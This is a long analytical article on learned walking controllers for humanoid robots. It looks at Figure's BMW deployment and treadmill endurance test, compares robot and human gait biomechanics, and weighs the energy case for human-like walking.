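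The reward also suggests why a human-like walk can make rough ground harder to handle. Wu and colleagues reward Digit for raising and lowering each foot along a set curve, and say they couldn't train a policy to handle uneven terrain without this term. They measure the foot's height from the robot's body because a robot without cameras can't measure where the ground is. A policy that copies a person's low steps on a flat floor leaves less clearance when the ground rises. The reward also penalises moving the arms away from their default position, so the results are evidence that RL can produce a sturdy walk but don't show whether such a walk can look human.

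Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues had already run a learned walking controller on a Digit robot outdoors in 2024. Since then, the main advance has been in the range of movements one policy can perform. Luo and colleagues now use a single policy for walking, dancing, kicking and crawling.

### One large tracker against specialists

SONIC is the published system most similar to System 0, the balance controller in Figure's Helix 02. Both learned by tracking a large collection of human motion. SONIC used 611 hours of motion and up to 42 million parameters, while System 0 used more than 1,000 hours and 10 million parameters. SONIC's largest training run used 128 graphics processors to simulate about 524,000 robots, compared with Figure's 200,000. Luo and colleagues removed stair climbing and sitting from the recordings because the robot could not perform them without the stairs or the seat.

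An earlier version of their paper reported success on 50 of 50 real-world movements. The current version reports that the real robot completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each, and the simulated robot completed all 124. The movements include dances, kicks, a high jump and a crouched walk, so these results do not give a success rate for ordinary walking. An attempt fails if the pelvis, a hand or a foot is more than 25 cm above or below its position in the recording. This test detects falls but would miss a heel strike that turned into a flat-footed step, so an attempt can succeed without an accurate gait.

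With so few attempts, the true failure rate is also uncertain. If the robot failed 3% of the time, it would still have about a one-in-nine chance of failing at most once in 124 movements.

Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with OpenHomie to test whether a general motion tracker can replace a specialised controller. OpenHomie is designed to follow velocity commands with the legs while an operator moves the arms. SONIC can't follow a velocity directly, so a second network converts the command into a short human-like movement for it to track. SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 simulated runs at up to 5 metres per second, and OpenHomie in 86.

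Most of that difference comes from speeds above normal walking pace. OpenHomie's survival rate collapsed above about 2 metres per second, roughly where people break into a run. In a separate test at 0.1 to 2 metres per second, its best version stayed upright in 95% of 80 runs. Luo and colleagues also mention that one controller is more accurate below about 2 metres per second and the other above it. Since OpenHomie did badly at high speeds, it must have been the more accurate one at walking pace. The general tracker matched the specialist at staying upright and had a far wider range, but it followed slow commands less precisely. This comparison took place only in simulation.

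SONIC also beat other trackers there. On types of movement missing from its training data, it succeeded 98.5% of the time, against 82.0% for BeyondMimic, which Luo and colleagues had retrained to follow many movements instead of one. But the test movements came from the same recording project as SONIC's training data, while BeyondMimic had learned from a different, smaller collection. On movements from an outside collection, SONIC succeeded 97.2% of the time and BeyondMimic 73.8%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison partly reflects the training data as well as the method.

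Their experiments with SONIC alone give better evidence that scale helps. Increasing the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters cut failures on unfamiliar movements from 2.0% to 0.4%. More data and more processors also helped SONIC, whereas OpenHomie did no better with 32 processors than with 8. Luo and colleagues argue that a reward for one task stops being informative once the policy has mastered it, while a large motion collection always contains something the policy still does badly. This supports Figure's decision to replace its walking reward with general motion tracking, although System 0 has a quarter as many parameters as the largest SONIC.

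In one demonstration of SONIC, Luo and colleagues dropped an 11 kg object onto the G1 from above its head, and the robot kept its balance and carried on. This seems to contradict the finding that tracking makes a robot easier to knock over, but the two trackers were trained very differently. Nedelchev and colleagues gave each policy a single recording. SONIC learned from about 317,000 clips, including martial arts and injured walks, so a posture that is strange for one movement may be familiar from another. It also trained with random errors in its target movements, which teaches a policy not to follow its targets too rigidly.

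The disturbances also differed. A falling object pushes mainly downwards, while the single-recording trackers had the most trouble with sideways shoves. One successful demonstration doesn't show how SONIC would handle a full range of shoves, and Luo and colleagues say it may lose its balance in extreme conditions or during very dynamic movements.

A large tracker's performance also depends on the software that sends it commands. Luo and colleagues connected SONIC to a model that interprets camera images and instructions, and compared two kinds of command. The robot put a soda can in a pedal bin in 60% of trials when the model sent a compact code that SONIC had learned during training, but it moved jerkily and never succeeded when the model sent explicit human poses. It opened the bin with a foot in 70% of trials with the code and 20% with the poses. Each task had only 10 to 20 trials, but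 the differences are large. In Helix 02, System 1 sends System 0 joint targets, which resemble the explicit poses more than the code. Small errors in those targets could therefore affect Figure's gait even if System 0 tracks them well.

### Carrying the results over to Figure 02

The G1 is the usual test robot because it is small and relatively easy to handle. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, it weighs 37.6 kg with an added computer and camera mount. Figure 02 is about 1.3 times as tall and 1.6 to 1.9 times as heavy. The time available to stop a fall grows with the square root of height, so Figure 02 has about 14% longer to place its foot. But supporting its body on a similarly bent knee takes more than twice the torque, and a motor near its limit has little torque left for a recovery step.

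The conflict between copying a recording and recovering from a shove comes from the reward, so it should occur in robots of any size. The factor of five probably won't carry over, because it also depends on the strength of the shoves, the motors and the weight on imitation. Randomization ranges carry over least well, since they have to cover the errors of a particular robot. The comparison between SONIC and a specialist carries over in part. A large motion collection should also help a bigger robot, but an advantage at running speed matters little for a humanoid that walks around a factory or kitchen.

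The comparisons also have a source of bias, because Nedelchev and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues each invented one of the methods they compared, chose the movements and speeds, and trained the rival controllers themselves. The 27% score for a method that another team used successfully shows how much this can lower a rival's score. Large differences under matched conditions, such as those between the three G1 controllers, are more convincing than a lead of a few percentage points over someone else's method.

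Hardware tests are often much smaller than the simulations they accompany. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports that its policy fell 21 times in 1,024 simulated 30-second runs, or about once every 24 minutes of movement. Its evidence from the physical G1 is a single continuous run with turns and side-steps. A real robot that fell ten times as often as the simulated one would still complete a one-minute run about two times in three.

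## What long runs of working robots show

In a ten-hour shift of continuous walking, a robot that falls every 24 minutes would fall about 25 times, and one that falls ten times as often would fall about 250 times, so the difference would be obvious within a day. Rarer faults take longer to appear. If a robot takes 93 steps a minute and falls once in every 100,000 steps, only about one in a thousand one-minute videos would show a fall, while a run of 1.2 million steps would include about 12.

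Long use also changes the robot. Gears wear and leave more play in the joints, cables that bend at every step can break, and joint sensors can drift from their zero point. Two robots that were nearly identical when new may therefore come to move differently, although they still run the same network. Domain randomization should cover some of these differences, but only months of use can show how much. Months of use also show how often a person has to step in, which an edited video can leave out. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) notes a significant gap between such demonstrations and proof that the same robots can do a task reliably and repeatedly.

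### The BMW deployment

After the short trial of 2024, Figure 02 went back to loading sheet metal at BMW's Spartanburg plant, this time for most of a year. The robots moved parts from racks or bins to a fixture, where industrial robot arms welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running, 90,000 parts loaded and 30,000 BMW X3s built with the robots' help. It estimates that the robots took at least 1.2 million steps and walked at least 200 miles (about 320 km). Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that there were two robots.

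Figure says this lasted 11 months. Torka, writing for BMW in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, says ten but quotes Adcock saying 11. Full shifts took up only part of that time. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, which fits Figure's mention of six months of daily running. The earlier months presumably went on testing.

The robot loaded three parts in each cycle, so 90,000 parts means 30,000 cycles, apparently one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, although the job required a cycle time of 84 seconds. At the required pace, the work would have taken only 700 hours. Slow early cycles, stoppages on BMW's line or faults in the robots could account for the other 550 hours, but Figure gives no breakdown.

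Figure also set two reliability targets. It wanted all three parts in place in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no human interventions. It didn't publish the results for either target. There must have been some interventions, because Figure credits "every intervention logged" with improving its next robot. Even a 99% success rate would have left about 300 failed cycles over the whole deployment.

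The robots did little walking for the hours they operated. They averaged 16 steps a minute and about 27 cm a step, roughly the length of an adult's foot. Each cycle took about 40 steps, or 11 metres. At a steady 93 steps a minute, all 1.2 million steps would fit into 215 hours, about a sixth of the running time. The robots presumably spent the rest standing at the racks or the fixture, or waiting.

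An average step of 27 cm suggests a lot of turning, side-stepping and lining up. The robot had to place parts to within 5 mm in two seconds, and Figure says this required quick, accurate foot placement. Heel strike and toe-off matter little in steps this short. Some strides between the racks and the fixture may have been longer, but a robot could do this job well without walking much like a person.

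Figure describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but doesn't give a count. The forearm failed most often. Figure had packed three joints into a small space that was hard to keep cool, along with a circuit board that relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In Figure 03, it removed the board and the moving cables, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the computer. Without failure counts for each part, it is unclear whether the legs failed almost as often as the forearm or not at all.

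Figure also built calibration tools to use at the plant, so that different robots would perform consistently. It mentions them alongside hand-eye coordination and does not say whether they covered the legs. If they did, Figure's "no tweaks" claim leaves out this adjustment to individual robots.

Torka writes that the project showed humanoids can do precise, repeatable work safely in real production, but BMW's account gives no measurements of reliability, such as the number of falls, breakdowns or interventions. BMW then began a second project at the plant with Figure 03, which suggests that the first went well enough. In the new project the robot sorts components into a trolley, and an automated tugger train or transport robot takes them to the assembly line, so the humanoid again has little need to walk far.

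### Whether the BMW robots used the learned walk

Neither company says which controller handled the walking at Spartanburg. Figure's phrase "precise yet adaptive locomotion" could describe either an engineered controller or a learned one.

BMW places the work in 2025, and Figure announced the new gait in March of that year, so Figure could have used the learned walk for much of the deployment. But a company with robots on an active production line has good reason to keep a controller that already works, and Figure was still replacing hand-written control code when it introduced System 0 in January 2026. The robots may also have changed controllers partway through, in which case the 1.2 million steps include both. The deployment is evidence that Figure 02 could walk around a factory workstation for months, but this can't be attributed to the learned policy without knowing which controller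 the robots used.

Figure has scrapped most of its Figure 02s, so new tests on the same robots are unlikely. It began retiring the model when it published the BMW results, and announced the scrapping on 30 September 2026 in *F.02 Decommission* (Figure AI, 2026). It said it was scrapping them because it had a growing number of Figure 03s, and that taking the old robots apart would have delayed Figure 04. Joints that had done hundreds of hours of factory work would have been useful for studying wear. Figure doesn't say whether it inspected the joints before melting the robots, or whether the two robots from BMW are among the few it kept.

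### Nine days on a treadmill

Figure's clearest evidence of sustained walking comes from a later robot, the Figure 03. On 19 October 2026 Adcock posted a time-lapse video of one on a treadmill and said it had walked for nine days in a row, covering 348 miles (560 km) in 1.2 million steps. The test was meant to find out how long the joints and drives would last and where they would fail, according to a South Korean newspaper report, *9일째 러닝머신 걷는 로봇…560km·120만 걸음 돌파* (이, 2026). The test was still going at the time.

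By coincidence, the step count matches Figure's estimate for the whole BMW deployment.

| | BMW plant | Treadmill |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Figure 02 | Figure 03 |
| Running time | 1,250 hours | 216 hours if it never stopped |
| Steps | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Distance | 320 km | 560 km |
| Average step | 0.27 m | 0.47 m |
| Average pace | 16 steps a minute | 93 steps a minute |
| Average speed | 0.07 m/s | 0.72 m/s |

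The treadmill averages for pace and speed are accurate only if the robot never stopped. If it stood still for a tenth of the nine days, it must have averaged about 103 steps a minute and 0.8 metres per second while walking. Stops do not affect the step length, which is distance divided by the number of steps.

Adults on level ground typically walk at 1.2 to 1.4 metres per second, taking 100 to 120 steps a minute of about 0.7 metres each. The robot walked at a little over half that speed, mostly because its steps were shorter. Figure 03 is about 1.70 metres tall, so its size doesn't explain the shorter steps. Figure's engineers may simply have chosen that speed for the treadmill. People also shorten their steps when they walk slowly, so the test doesn't show that the robot can't take longer ones.

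This is a demanding test of the hardware, because each leg took the robot's weight about 600,000 times. Gear wear would have changed how the joints responded by the ninth day. If the same network ran throughout without changes, the robot's continued walking would also be some evidence that the policy tolerates wear.

If a single robot completed the nine-day run without falling, that would also suggest that falls on a treadmill happen less than about once every 72 hours. A robot that fell at random at that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through nine days without a fall. With one fall per 72 hours of walking, a household robot that walked for an hour a day would fall about five times a year, and walking around a house is harder than walking on a treadmill.

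But Figure has not shown that the run was free of falls, or that one robot did it all. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) notes that Figure did not say whether the same robot walked throughout, or whether it stopped for maintenance. According to Schock (2026), in *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03*, Adcock published no test log and no record of repairs or interventions. If Figure had replaced a knee on the fifth day, for example, the test would not show that a robot can walk that long without repair.

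The conditions were also easy. The surface was flat and each step was much like the one before, with no turns, obstacles or load. A visible cable supplied power, so the run did not test battery life. The cable presumably also prevented the loss of torque that comes with a draining battery.

It is also unclear how the robot stayed on the belt. At 0.72 metres per second, a 1% error in its speed would move it 43 cm along the treadmill every minute, and it would soon walk off one end. A blind controller can't detect that drift, so the robot must have had other help, perhaps from its cameras, an operator or software that adjusted its speed. Figure had added camera input to System 0 by April 2026, so the treadmill robot was probably running a later controller than the blind policy of 2025, as well as being a later model.

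### The parcel-sorting broadcast

Another Figure endurance run received a lot of attention but involved very little walking. In May 2026 the company streamed Figure 03 robots sorting packages at a conveyor belt, where they had to find each barcode and turn it face down. Figure planned an eight-hour shift but extended it to 200 hours. Heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three robots handled 249,560 packages in that time.

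When one robot ran low on power, another replaced it and the first went to a wireless charger. heise gives a battery life of about four hours, while Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours* describes eight-hour shifts. Both could be right if each robot worked two four-hour turns a day. Either way, no single robot worked for 200 hours, and an equal share would be about 67 hours.

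A change every four hours would mean about 50 changes in all. If each involved one robot walking 5 metres to the belt and another walking 5 metres away, the three robots would have walked about 500 metres in total. The treadmill robot covered that distance in 12 minutes. The broadcast shows that a Figure 03 can keep its balance for hours while reaching for packages, but standing on two feet is much easier than walking, which requires the robot to catch its body at every step.

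Adcock said there had been no failures in the 200 hours, but he evidently meant hardware failures, because the robots dropped some packages and put others down badly. Hardware failures matter to a factory that wants its robots to keep running, but a robot with working hardware can still fall over.

### Falls, injuries and repairs

None of the accounts of these three runs mentions a robot injuring anyone, and none reports whether a robot fell. The closest thing to a safety record is BMW's statement that humanoids can work safely, but it leaves out whether people worked within reach of the robots and what would have counted as an incident. Schock says that truly independent measurements of humanoid reliability do not yet exist.

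A useful record of the learned walk would include the number of falls per hour spent walking, which controller was running, leg repairs, and every time someone steadied, reset or restarted a robot. Figure probably has much of this information. In its April 2026 post on production, Figure describes software that tracks the health and location of each robot in its fleet, and a repair service that reports field failures to its engineers. It also mentions recall campaigns but doesn't say which parts they involved.

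Running hours are a poor substitute, partly because Figure's robots have what that post calls "fallback ladders", software that lets a robot with a minor fault carry on at reduced performance. This sensibly keeps the work moving, but if a robot with a worn knee slows down and takes shorter steps, its hours still count towards the total even though its walk has become worse.

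## Whether the gait is human-like and whether that helps

Figure's post supports its claim that its robots look human when they walk with videos, but it has no measurements of how closely the gait matches a person's or of what the robots gain from it. The quality of a walk is hard to judge from running hours, and a video shows only how the walk looks. A robot could look human while its joints worked quite differently from a person's. Even a robot that moved exactly like a person might use more energy, or wear out sooner, than one that shuffled. Figure's stated reason for wanting a human-like walk is largely a preference. Over time, it wants its robot "to move more like a human".

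### How human it looks

The reporters who compared Figure's old and new walks knew which was which. A fairer test would hide that from the viewers. *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies* (2025), a study of robot dogs, describes a suitable design. The researchers filmed each gait from the same angles and showed people the videos in pairs, because it is hard to rate a gait with nothing to compare it to. Figure could do the same with unlabelled clips of its two walks and ask viewers which looks more natural. If the walks were equally natural, there would be only about a 2% chance that 21 or more of 30 viewers would pick the new one.

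A robot's metal and plastic body may also sway viewers, however well it moves. *Towards Motion Turing Test* (2026) avoids this by showing every movement on the same computer-generated human figure. Thirty students and researchers aged 20 to 30 watched 1,000 five-second clips of people and humanoids and scored each from 0 to 5 for human-likeness. The team discarded the scores of five raters who disagreed too much with the rest. People scored higher than simulated humanoids in all seven kinds of action compared. The gap was small for waving (3.70 against 3.35), larger for running (3.73 against 2.45) and largest for jumping (4.43 against 1.97). Physical robots scored lower overall than simulated ones.

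Walking was not among the seven actions, so these scores do not show how a good robot walk would rate. A robot's score means little without a human score for comparison, since real people running averaged only 3.73 out of 5. The raters who remained agreed only moderately about which clips looked more human, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 between each rater and the group, so a handful of journalists may not be a reliable panel.

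People can like a robot's human-like movement somewhat more than they trust the robot. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged how human a robot's movements looked as it wrote letters of the alphabet, then answered questions about working with such a robot. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, their preference for human-like behaviour averaged 3.76, their willingness to collaborate 3.43 and their trust 3.24. The robot was only writing, so these answers may not apply to a 60 or 70 kg machine that walks past people and could fall on them. To find out whether Figure's new gait makes people more comfortable, researchers would have to put people near the robot and ask them about the old and new gaits.

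### How closely it moves like a person

Biomechanists compare walks with several kinds of measurement:

- the angles of the hip, knee and ankle at each point of the gait cycle, from 0 to 100%, so that they can compare quick and slow steps;
- the force between foot and ground, including how suddenly it rises at landing;
- the length and timing of steps, such as the share of the cycle that each foot spends on the ground;
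- the symmetry of left and right. If one step is 50 cm long and the next 46 cm, for example, they differ by about 8% of their average.

To compare two joint-angle curves, researchers often calculate a correlation. If xₖ is the person's angle at point k of the cycle, yₖ is the robot's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

r = Σ(xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₖ − x̄)² · Σ(yₖ − ȳ)²]

The correlation is 1 if the curves have the same shape and about 0 if they are unrelated, regardless of how far the joint bends. Suppose a person's knee moves between 5 and 65 degrees, and a robot's knee moves with the same pattern between 20 and 50. The correlation is 1, although the robot never straightens its leg. A robot could therefore have a high correlation and still walk with the crouch that made older robots look so mechanical.

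*Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used measures of this kind to compare a Unitree G1 with 22 adults at 28 speeds, from 0.5 to 1.85 metres per second. The robot ran Unitree's own controller, which the company trained with RL and imitation, the combination Figure describes. Its hip and knee angles matched the human ones well, with correlations mostly above 0.8. The ankle matched less well, and at low speeds a peak characteristic of the human ankle curve shrank or disappeared.

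The forces behind the movement differed more than the movement itself. The G1's knees put much more energy into each stride than human knees do, and its ankles much less. Its left and right legs also shared the work less evenly, especially at low speed. The team's measure of left-right differences in joint work was 3.37 for the robot and 0.31 for people at 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.25 and 0.14 at 1.5 metres per second. Figure 03's treadmill average of 0.72 metres per second falls in the range where the G1 was least like a person, so a walk that looks good at a brisk pace could still be awkward at the slower speeds needed in a kitchen.

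Feng and colleagues used estimated torques and had no motion capture or foot-pressure data for the robot. They inferred the moment of landing from sudden changes in ankle angle, so they couldn't tell how hard the foot hit the ground. The people walked on a treadmill, but the robot, a G1, walked on a floor because it drifted sideways on the treadmill. These weaknesses make the exact numbers uncertain but are unlikely to explain such a large shift of work from the ankle to the knee. Figure 02 could have the same differences from human walking, and its videos would not show them.

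### Energy per metre

The usual measure of a walker's efficiency is its cost of transport, the energy it uses divided by its weight times the distance it covers. For a robot of mass m that walks at speed v and uses power P,

cost of transport = P/(mgv)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. For example, an invented 70 kg robot that draws 300 W from its battery at 1 metre per second has a cost of transport of 300/(70 × 9.81 × 1), or about 0.44. The result has no units, so it allows comparisons between machines of different sizes.

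Comparing costs of transport only works if the speeds are similar. Suppose 100 W of the 300 W runs the robot's computers and sensors. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second and its motors need half as much power, the total is 200 W and the cost of transport rises to 0.58. The motors use as much energy per metre as before, but the computers and sensors run for twice as long to cover each metre.

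The comparison also has to use the same measure of energy. An engineer can measure all the power a robot draws from its battery or only the mechanical work at its joints, which leaves out heat in the motors and friction in the gears. Studies of people measure metabolic energy, usually after subtracting the energy used to stand still. Figure's power reward shows that the company wanted an efficient walk but doesn't establish whether the resulting walk is efficient.

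### What heel strikes and a rising hip save

In *Heel-strike mechanics reveal evolutionary trade-offs in hominin bipedalism*, Holowka, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy people save by landing on the heel. Eleven people walked on a treadmill at about 1.25 metres per second, once normally, landing heel-first, and once landing on the outer front part of the foot before lowering the heel. A wearable device measured their oxygen use and carbon dioxide output. Excluding the energy used for standing, heel-first walking used 2.59 joules per kilogram per metre and the other gait used 3.46.

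From these results, the team estimated that people use 26 to 41% more energy when they walk without a heel strike. A Penn State press release, *‘Heel-strike’ allowed early humans to walk farther at cost of high impact* (Tutella, 2026), wrongly reports this as a saving of 26 to 41%. If walking with a heel strike uses 100 units of energy and walking without one uses 126, the heel strike saves 26 of the 126 units, or 21%. By the same calculation, an increase of 41% is a saving of 29%. NYIT's *The Evolutionary Significance of Humans’ Unique Heel-Toe Walking Pattern* reports the result correctly.

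Some of the difference may be due to practice. The participants had walked heel-first all their lives and rehearsed the other gait for as little as 10 minutes, although the rest of the leg moved much as usual. Even so, according to Holowka and colleagues, the effect is considerably greater than the extra energy people used in an earlier experiment when they walked without swinging their arms. If the same were true of robots, Figure's heel strikes would save more energy than its arm swing.

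The experiment did not test the flat-footed landing of older robots. On average, the participants' feet were tilted 16 degrees toe-up in the normal gait and 5 degrees toe-down in the other. A flat foot is closer to the second, so a person who walked flat-footed might lose much of the saving.

A separate simulation concerns the level hips that go with a crouched walk. *Human-Like Hip Motion Cuts Modeled Biped Robot Walking Energy by 14%* (Nandi, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that compared two gaits of a simulated biped. The hips stayed at a fixed height in one gait, while in the other they rose when one leg supported the body and sank when both feet were on the ground, as a person's do. The planned movement was otherwise the same. The rising and falling hips reduced energy use per metre by about 14%, mostly because the knee of the supporting leg did less work.

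This is close to the change from Figure's old walk to its new one, but the simulated robot was very simple. It had a trunk and two legs, moved only forwards and up and down, and followed a planned path. Its supporting ankle stayed in one place during a step, so the model could not include rolling from heel to toe. The robot also never had to recover from a shove or keep itself from falling sideways. The 14% is a plausible estimate of the mechanical work that straighter knees save, but not a prediction for Figure 02.

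### Why motors may not save what muscles save

A heel strike may help people in several ways. It lets the point of support travel further forward under the foot, which in effect lengthens the leg. It may change which muscles work and when. The fatty pad under the heel may also absorb energy that muscles would otherwise absorb, and muscles use energy even when braking. A robot with a suitable foot could gain the longer effective leg. It has less to gain from the heel pad, because an electric motor can return some energy to the battery when braking, if the gears and electronics allow it.

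Straighter knees should reduce the load on motors as well as muscles. Consider a 70 kg robot standing on one leg, with a thigh and shin of 45 cm each and its hip directly above its ankle. With the knee bent by 15 degrees, the knee motor has to produce about 40 N·m to hold the body up. At 5 degrees it needs only about 13 N·m. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so a third of the torque produces about a ninth of the heat. The simulated 14% saving counts only mechanical work, not this heat, so the saving in battery power could be larger.

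Toe-off also has a mechanical basis. At each change of feet, the body has been moving down over the trailing leg and has to start moving up over the leading one. If the legs are rigid and make an angle of 2α with each other, a landing without any push-off removes this much energy from a body of mass m and speed v:

½mv² sin²(2α)

A push along the trailing leg just before the landing redirects the body in advance. The robot can then keep its speed with a push that costs only

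½mv² tan²α

For a 70 kg robot with 90 cm legs, 50 cm steps and a speed of 1 metre per second, these come to about 10 joules and 3 joules per step. At two steps a second, the push-off saves 14 W, which is a large share of the energy lost at landing but only about 5% of the 300 W in the invented example.

A person's Achilles tendon helps with this push by stretching during stance and springing back at toe-off. Most humanoids have no such spring, so an ankle motor must supply the energy at the moment of the push. The G1 also has no toe joint, so its foot can't bend as a person's does when the heel lifts.

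### A measurement on a real robot

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* tests more directly whether copying people saves energy. The team trained G1 policies with and without a reward for moving like recorded human walkers, then measured the mechanical work at the joints as the physical robot walked forwards. The cost of transport was 0.581 without the reward and 0.521 with it, about 10% lower. With the reward, the robot also stood more upright and swung its arms more naturally.

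In simulation, the saving at matched speeds was about 12%, but the human examples also raised the share of runs in which the robot counted as stuck from almost zero to 16%, partly because it took longer to get up to speed. The team mostly fixed this by changing the early stages of training. They tilted gravity by up to 5 degrees, as if the robot were walking downhill, rewarded steady progress, and penalised putting extra energy into the walk. They removed all of this help before training ended. The share of stuck runs fell to about 5%, and the cost of transport on the physical robot fell to 0.436.

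This last improvement of 16% is especially relevant to Figure's videos because the robots trained with and without the downhill start were hard to tell apart by eye. Viewers could see that a robot had learned from human motion, but not which of two human-looking walks used less energy.

The measured 0.436 is not comparable with the invented robot's 0.44, because the researchers left out motor heat and gear losses. They also tested only one policy of each kind on the robot, with two to six passes in each direction. Even the policies that learned from people divided the work between their joints differently from people. The table gives each joint's share of the energy the legs put into a forward stride in simulation, before the downhill start was added, and the ranges the researchers cite for people.

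| | Ankle | Knee | Hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 without human motion | 5% | 31% | 64% |
| G1 with human motion | 11% | 17% | 72% |
| People | 40–50% | 14–17% | 40–50% |

Training with human examples brought the knee's share of the work close to a person's and doubled the ankle's share, but the ankle still did far less than a person's. The reward compared only positions and movements, so it didn't encourage the robot to divide the work among its joints as people do. The G1s that Feng and colleagues tested relied heavily on their knees, while these G1s relied on their hips. Two human-looking walks on the same model of robot can therefore use the joints quite differently, and neither of these walks has a human push-off.

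### What impacts mean for gearboxes

Landing with a heel strike saves people energy but also jolts them. Holowka and colleagues found that the force peak just after landing was about 2.7 to 3.1 times as high with a heel strike as with a landing on the front of the foot, and the force rose 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. The highest force over the whole step hardly changed. People cope with these jolts because they have large leg joints and broad heel bones, and the team found little evidence that the jolts harm healthy tissue.

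A robot needs an engineered equivalent. Suppose its shin and foot together weigh 5 kg and come down at 0.5 metres per second. Stopping them in 5 milliseconds takes an average force of 500 newtons. A soft heel that lengthens the stop to 20 milliseconds cuts this to 125 newtons. With a nearly straight leg, much of the force passes through the knee without twisting it, but a force of 500 newtons on a heel 5 cm behind the ankle produces a torque of 25 N·m at the ankle.

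The gears make such jolts worse. With a gear ratio of N, the motor's rotor turns N times as fast as the joint and is N² times as hard to accelerate from the joint's side. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² acts like 0.01 kg·m² behind a 10:1 gearbox and like 1 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox. When the ground suddenly twists the ankle, a heavily geared motor barely gives way, and the gear teeth take the load. The teeth don't repair themselves as bone does, so the damage adds up over a long run like the one on the treadmill. Figure's post doesn't give the gear ratios of Figure 02 or the stiffness of its soles.

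Heel strikes may also be noisy. Nathan Thompson, who worked on the heel-strike study, told Tutella that people sneak across a creaky floor on the balls of their feet because this loads the floor more gently. Feng and colleagues suggest instead that unnatural robot gaits make annoying noise and wear out the robot's feet, but they did not test this. A robot that slaps its flat feet down could well be louder than one that rolls from a cushioned heel. The sole and the landing speed probably affect the noise more than which part of the foot lands first.

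### Should humanoids walk like people?

Companies often justify the humanoid shape by pointing out that people built homes and workplaces for human bodies. This is a good argument for giving a robot human size, legs and hands, but a weaker one for making it walk with heel strikes, since a robot that shuffles on bent knees fits through the same doors and reaches the same shelves.

A better reason for a human-like gait is that human motion data is available, and using it spares engineers from designing each movement separately, as it did with System 0. A robot trained on this data will tend to walk somewhat like a person, whether or not that is the best walk for it. This helps the engineers, but it can make the robot less robust if the training makes it follow the recordings too strictly, as the shove tests on the G1 showed.

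People nearby may also find a human-like walk easier to predict. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues that an observer should be able to anticipate a robot's goal and timing from its movement alone. In a corridor, people judge from someone's stride whether that person is about to stop or turn, and they might do the same with a robot. But the paper's experiment involved one robot, one operator and a reaching task, so the benefit for walking is still a hypothesis. A familiar gait could also mislead people into assuming that the robot will see them and step aside, and Figure's 2025 walking policy did not use cameras.

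The main argument against copying people is that robots have different bodies, so the most efficient walk for a robot may be one that no person would use. Agility Robotics' Digit, for example, has legs that fold backwards like a bird's. Engineers can also pursue efficiency directly. *ECO* (2026) describes training a small humanoid called BRUCE with an explicit limit on energy use. On the real robot, the resulting walk used less than half the motor power of one trained with ordinary RL, and about a sixth of the power of an engineered controller's walk. The team chose runs at similar but not identical speeds for this comparison. These differences are much larger than the 10% that human motion saved on the G1, but the robots and measurements differ too much for a direct comparison.

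On flat floors, wheels are usually better than legs. A 70 kg wheeled machine with a rolling resistance of 2% of its weight needs about 14 W to keep moving at 1 metre per second, not counting motor losses. That is as much power as a good push-off saves the invented walking robot. With a wide enough base, the wheeled machine also stays upright when its power fails. Legs are worth the extra energy and risk of falling where a robot has to climb stairs or step over things. In those places, well-placed feet and enough clearance matter more than a natural-looking stride.
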